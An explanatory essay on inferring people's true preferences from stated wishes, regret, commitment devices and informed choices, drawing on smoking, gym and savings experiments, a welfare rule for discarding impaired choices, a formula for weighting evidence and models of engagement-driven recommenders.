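The smoker who lights up on nine evenings in ten may also say they want to quit, regret last night's cigarette, or pay for a course that makes smoking harder. Most people would take this as evidence that the cigarettes are mistakes. Talking and paying are behaviour too, so the impossibility theorem still applies. A modeller who relies on them must assume that they reflect what the smoker wants better than the cigarettes do. But this is a much smaller assumption than a complete theory of how the smoker plans, and researchers can test parts of it.

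### What people say they want

The cheapest evidence is a stated reward, meaning what a person says they want. How much it reveals depends on the question.

Broad questions about what people value reveal little about what they want. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed a dataset in which 1,396 people rated the importance of seven qualities of AI responses, such as accuracy and safety, and then scored 29,347 responses from 21 language models. Three of the seven qualities had an average importance of about 87 or more out of 100, so these ratings did little to distinguish one person from another. People who prioritised a quality favoured responses from models that other participants considered strong on it, but not responses that did better on a measure of that quality calculated from the text. Features the survey left out, such as length and formatting,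 were at least as closely related to the scores as these text measures were.

Specific requests were more informative. People who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their scores, even if they had asked in an earlier conversation. Still, personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the whole group improved them by 1.11 points.

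When people's stated priorities don't match the scores they give, the mismatch doesn't show which is wrong. Someone who says they value accuracy but gives high scores to long answers may be mistaking length for accuracy, or the longer answers may contain more of the facts they want. Checking the answers for errors would help show which explanation is right, but collecting more scores would not.

People do much better when the question is about one particular thing. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied MovieLens, a film recommendation site that asked members how they expected to rate films they hadn't seen. These guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with the ratings the members later gave, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for recommenders that the researchers trained on up to 33 million ratings. Adding a member's guess to the information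 the recommenders used reduced the squared error by 26%. For old films that many people had rated, the recommenders did as well as the members or better.

Only 551 of the 26,020 guesses were followed by a rating at least a day later, so the comparison mostly leaves out films that members decided not to watch. A guess might also influence the later rating. To check this, the researchers looked at films that members had rated years earlier and later reported as unseen. The guesses for these films still had a correlation of 0.67 with the old ratings, which they could not have affected.

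This is good evidence that people know things about their tastes that don't appear in their records. But it concerns how much they will enjoy something, whereas smokers tend to misjudge whether they will stick to a plan.

### Later regret

Regret has an advantage over a forecast because the person has now experienced the consequences. But regret can mislead, because people often judge a decision by how it turned out. Suppose insurance costs $20 and covers a 1% chance of losing $5,000. The expected loss is $50, so buying it is sensible, yet 99 buyers in 100 won't make a claim and may regret the expense. A modeller who counted regrets would conclude that most buyers had made a mistake. It is better to ask buyers whether they would make the same choice again, knowing only what they knew then.

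If Loewenstein is right that people forget how strong a craving was, a smoker who regrets a cigarette the next morning may be forgetting the relief it brought. Regret during the craving, like that of the former heroin user Loewenstein quotes, is stronger evidence because the person can still feel the craving.

### Choices made in advance

A person who chooses a day ahead does not yet face the temptation, but may fail to foresee how they will feel, as happened to the women who planned to give birth without anaesthesia. A modeller therefore needs a way to measure how much people want to change their later behaviour.

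*Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Members predicted how often they would go over the next four weeks if they earned various amounts per visit, then said how much they would pay for those incentives.

Suppose a member expects to go eight times. Raising the incentive by 10 cents a visit would earn them about 80 cents. Someone who expects to go as often as they want to would pay about 80 cents for the increase, because they would be nearly indifferent to any extra visit it led to. If the member would pay $1, the other 20 cents is the value they place on being pushed to go more. If they expect the increase to lead to a tenth of an extra visit, that comes to $2 per extra visit. In the experiment, the average was between $1.78 and $3.00, so members typically expected to go less often than they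 wanted to.

### Paying to remove one's own options

A commitment device is an arrangement that restricts someone's own later options or penalises them for some choices. It looks like especially strong evidence, because there seems to be no reason to give up an option except to avoid choosing it. Many people accept such offers:

| Study | Offer | Share who accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ashraf and colleagues | Savings account with restricted access | 28% |
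| John | Savings plan with regular instalments and a penalty for defaulting | 27% |
| John | Savings account with restricted withdrawals | 42% |
| Carrera and colleagues | $80 only for going to the gym at least 8, 12 or 16 times in four weeks | 64%, 49% and 32% |
| Carrera and colleagues | $80 only for going fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times | 27% to 34% |

In Ashraf, Karlan and Yin's *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), 202 of the 710 clients of a Philippine bank who received the offer accepted it. Anett John later ran an experiment in the Philippines with 913 people on low incomes, and Innovations for Poverty Action's *When Commitment Fails* reports the acceptance rates for the two products in that experiment.

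The gym members could have had the $80 with no conditions, so accepting a condition could never earn them more. Accepting one made sense only if they wanted the threat of losing the money to change their behavior. Members whom the researchers randomly gave the 12-visit condition did go to the gym 3.5 more times.

The last row of the table is a problem for this interpretation. Few people need help to stay away from the gym, yet more than a quarter of members accepted a condition that penalised them for going. Carrera and colleagues report in a later version of the paper that about half of those who accepted a condition for going more also accepted one for going less, which someone who wants to go more has no reason to accept. The researchers ruled out simple confusion between the two offers and concluded that many members had misjudged what the conditions were worth. Whether members accepted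 a condition was also unrelated to how much they would pay to be pushed into going.

A modeller who saw a member accept the 12-visit condition would therefore learn very little about whether that member had a self-control problem. If people with and without the problem are equally likely to accept, then by Bayes' rule acceptance doesn't change the odds that a member has it. A refusal is weak evidence too. Naive people see no need for a commitment device, and people who do foresee the problem may still refuse because they don't know what will come up over the next four weeks.

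Commitment devices can also harm the people who choose them. Carrera and colleagues estimate that gym members who accepted a contract to go more often lost an average of $7.91 to $18.69, depending on the number of visits required. Many missed the target and lost the money, while others put off going and then went too often near the end. In a savings programme in the Philippines, people chose their own instalments and penalties, and 55% of those who signed up defaulted. John suggests that they chose penalties too small to overcome their self-control problems, which would happen if they knew about these problems but underestimated them.

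### Choices made with better information

If someone changes their choice after learning an accurate fact, the earlier choice was probably based on a mistake about that fact. For example, a woman who has been walking past a nearby shop might go in once a sign shows that it is open.

In the gym experiment, researchers told some members how often they had gone in the past and that people at this gym tended to overestimate their future visits. These members forecast their visits more realistically and were willing to pay more to be pushed into going, but fewer of them accepted a condition that they go more often or lose $80. Some of the other members probably accepted because they were overconfident and didn't realise how likely they were to lose the money.

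People may not use a fact they are given. An earlier version of the message gave only the number of past visits and hardly changed anyone's forecasts. Whoever chooses the facts can also steer the result, for example by telling a smoker about lung cancer but not about how hard withdrawal is. And information can correct a false belief without removing a temptation. A smoker who knows all the risks and still smokes may value smoking highly or may be unable to resist it.

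### A rule for discarding choices

In 2009, Bernheim and Rangel proposed a rule that uses such evidence to rank options. They describe a choice by the available options and by the conditions in which the person made it, such as the time of day or the presence of a cue. The analyst discards choices made under conditions that impair judgement, as shown by evidence from psychology or neuroscience. The remaining choices then determine the ranking:

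x is better than y if the person never chooses y in any remaining situation where both are available

If the person chooses x in one remaining situation and y in another, the rule leaves the two unranked. The analyst doesn't need a reward function or a model of the planner.

An invented record for the smoker shows how it works:

| Situation | Choice | Reason to discard it |
|---|---|---|
| In a bar where friends are smoking | Smokes | A cue may have triggered the choice |
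| At home, with no cigarettes in sight | Abstains | None |
| In the morning, choosing for that evening | Abstains | None |
| In the morning, after reading that light smoking is harmless | Smokes | A false belief |

With all four rows, the rule can't rank smoking and abstaining. Without the first and last rows, it ranks abstaining higher. This holds even if the smoker spends nine evenings in ten at the bar, because the rule doesn't count how often each situation occurs. It can therefore favor the option the smoker chooses less often, which fitting a single β to the smoker's record could not do.

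The same feature makes the rule fragile. If the smoker smokes even one cigarette at home by accident, the rule no longer ranks abstaining above smoking. A modeller who expects slips could instead fit a Boltzmann model to the remaining choices. If the smoker abstains on nine quiet evenings in ten, the fitted value of abstaining is 2.2 higher than that of smoking at β = 1. The standard method, applied to the full record, favoured smoking by the same amount.

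### Who decides which choices count

Deciding which choices to discard is the hard part, as with the women who planned to avoid anaesthesia and then asked for it during labour. The rule supports withholding the anaesthetic if the analyst discards their requests because severe pain narrows attention, but providing it if the analyst discards their plans because people can't foresee pain well. If the analyst discards neither, the rule gives no answer. There is evidence for both kinds of impairment, so the science doesn't determine whether the plans or the requests should count.

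Gul and Pesendorfer would not discard either choice. In their view, choices are the only sound data about welfare, and an economist who sets some aside is substituting their own judgement for the person's. They would explain the smoker's reversals with their model of temptation, which takes into account the effort of resisting. Suppose the smoker would abstain in either of two bars but pays $5 more to drink in the one where nobody smokes. Paying the extra $5 suggests that the smoker finds resisting unpleasant, which a record of cigarettes smoked would not show.

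This is a reasonable objection to analysts who ignore the burden of self-control, but a less convincing reason to accept every choice. The gym members who accepted conditions both for going more and for going less made the kind of advance choice that Gul and Pesendorfer rely on, and at least some of those choices were mistakes.

But Gul and Pesendorfer are right that economists' estimates of harm depend on whose view they adopt. Carrera and colleagues estimate that gym members have an average present-bias factor b of 0.55 but believe it is 0.84, and that a visit has a long-run benefit of $9.66. Members therefore ignore almost half of that benefit when deciding whether to go, which the researchers count as an average harm of $4.39 per missed visit. That figure depends on judging the choice by members' long-run preferences, and it would be zero if the researchers used members' preferences at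 the moment of deciding.

### Combining several kinds of evidence

A modeller with several kinds of evidence has to decide how much weight each deserves. The framework of Jeon and colleagues, which treats many kinds of behaviour as Boltzmann-rational choices, gives a formula for this:

P(all the evidence | r) = Π [exp(βᵢ × r(cᵢ)) / Σ exp(βᵢ × r(c))]

The product runs over the pieces of evidence i. For each one, cᵢ is what the person chose, the sum runs over every option c they could have chosen, and βᵢ is how reliably they choose in that situation. The modeller also has to specify what each option amounts to in the world, which Jeon and colleagues call grounding. For example, "I want to quit" might amount to a future without cigarettes.

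Suppose that either smoking or abstaining is better by 1, and the modeller initially thinks both equally likely. The smoker has said once that they want to quit (β = 3) and has chosen five times, a day ahead, to abstain (β = 1). Together these multiply the odds in favour of abstaining by exp(3 + 5), or about 3,000. The result then depends on the β that the modeller gives to the evenings themselves, when the smoker smokes nine times in ten:

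| β for the evenings | After 10 evenings | After 100 evenings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Even odds | 10³¹ to 1 for smoking |
| 0.5 | 55 to 1 for abstaining | 10¹⁴ to 1 for smoking |
| 0.1 | 1,300 to 1 for abstaining | Even odds |
| 0 | 3,000 to 1 for abstaining | 3,000 to 1 for abstaining |

Services record behaviour automatically but rarely ask people what they want, so the behavioural data will eventually outweigh all other evidence unless its β is zero. Setting β to zero amounts to discarding those choices, as Bernheim and Rangel's rule does. The values of β therefore reflect the modeller's assumption about which choices count as evidence of what people want.

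The formula also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent given the reward function. If the smoker made all five advance choices one morning in a burst of resolve, they should count as little more than one choice.

Being wrong about which options a person had can distort an inference about what they want as much as a wrong β can. Jeon and colleagues point out that a robot standing still would satisfy the instruction "Do not go into the water", but that someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so. Similarly, never smoking again is one way to satisfy "I want to smoke less", but a smoker who wanted to stop completely would probably have said that. The options also depend on who is listening. If a smoker would feel unable to tell a doctor "I'm happy smoking", then "I want to quit" was almost the only thing they could say, so it reveals little about what they want.

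A modeller can also use the framework to choose what to ask next. The modeller calculates how much the answer to each kind of question is expected to reduce uncertainty about the reward, and can subtract a penalty for the burden of asking. In tests by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the best choice early on, and comparisons were better for refining the estimate later. MovieLens users left 98.8% of the prompts asking for a guess unanswered, so the burden of asking isn't trivial.

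The kind of feedback someone chooses to give is also evidence of what they want. A person who switches a robot off could have corrected it instead, which suggests that a correction wouldn't have been enough. Similarly, someone who deletes an app may have thought that changing its settings wouldn't be enough. But Jeon and colleagues warn that if the model of the person is wrong, learning from all this feedback can produce a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

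### Recommendation systems

Recommendation systems face this problem because they have vast records of what people do but very little evidence of whether people are glad they did it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how a platform run solely for its users' welfare can still harm them by taking their behaviour as evidence of what they want.

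Like Peysakhovich's dieter, their user has an impulsive system 1 and a deliberate system 2. System 2 decides whether to visit the platform, but after each item, with probability p, system 1 moves straight on to the next one before system 2 can intervene. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". While system 2 is still interested, each item is worth v on average, and spending the same time elsewhere would be worth W. After each item, system 2 stays interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing, but the user stays until system 1 lets go. For a user who visits at all, the averages are

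items per session = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W) / (1 − q) − W × p / (1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the time when system 2 is interested, and the second covers the time when the user would rather leave. If the value would be negative, the user stays away. With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give:

| Content | Items per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
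| q = 0.9, p = 0 | 10 | 10 |
| q = 0.9, p = 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| q = 0.9, p = 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| q = 0.9, p = 0.91 | 20 | 0 |
| q = 0.9, p = 0.95 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |
| q = 0.95, p = 0 | 19 | 19 |

(The values of q and p in the fourth and last rows are rounded.) A session of 19 items can be worth 1 or 19 to the user, and the platform can't tell which from its length. If the platform makes its content more moreish and keeps the changes that lengthen sessions, engagement rises steadily while the user gets less and less value. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises engagement gives the user exactly zero value. If the content becomes even slightly more moreish than that, the user quits.

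Moreishness isn't always bad, since content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable. If v rises by 0.4 × p, the user is best off at p = 0.5, where a visit is worth 11 instead of 10. Engagement is highest at p = 0.93, where the value is again zero. Removing everything moreish would also leave this user slightly worse off than at p = 0.5.

In this model, opening the app is a better guide to what the user wants than scrolling, because system 2 always decides whether to open it. A platform could apply Bernheim and Rangel's rule by ignoring scrolling and using only visits as evidence. But a visit shows only that the user expects some benefit, not how much, and real people often open apps out of habit. Experiments in which people stop using social media provide more direct evidence. Kleinberg and colleagues cite studies in which people who stopped seemed no less happy, and some seemed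 happier.

Researchers have also compared engagement-based ranking with what users say they want. In a 2023 audit of Twitter, Smitha Milli and colleagues found that users liked the political posts selected by its engagement-based ranking no more than those in a chronological feed. The ranking also amplified angry posts hostile to the other political side. Ranking by stated preferences reduced this hostility, but may have shown people more posts from their own side.

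Recommenders that predict ratings instead of engagement have a related weakness. Chen and colleagues looked at the hundred films that MovieLens ranked highest for each member. Its predictions put pairs of these films in the right order 56% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 70% for the member's own guesses. Asking members about a few films near the top of the list could therefore be worthwhile, even though most would ignore the question.

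People can also describe their tastes in their own words. Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026), in *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, compared such descriptions with records of users' past interactions. The descriptions gave much better predictions for users with little history and remained competitive as the history grew. Combining the two worked best. Written reviews of individual items may add less. *How Much Do Reviews Really Contribute?* (2026) describes their value to an already well-tuned recommender as unresolved.

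A description can also include a wish that no record of clicks could show, such as "I watch prank videos late at night and wish I didn't." But a recommender trained to predict clicks would learn from that sentence to recommend prank videos late at night. To act on the wish, the designers would have to train the recommender on something other than clicks, such as how satisfied the user is the next day with what they watched.
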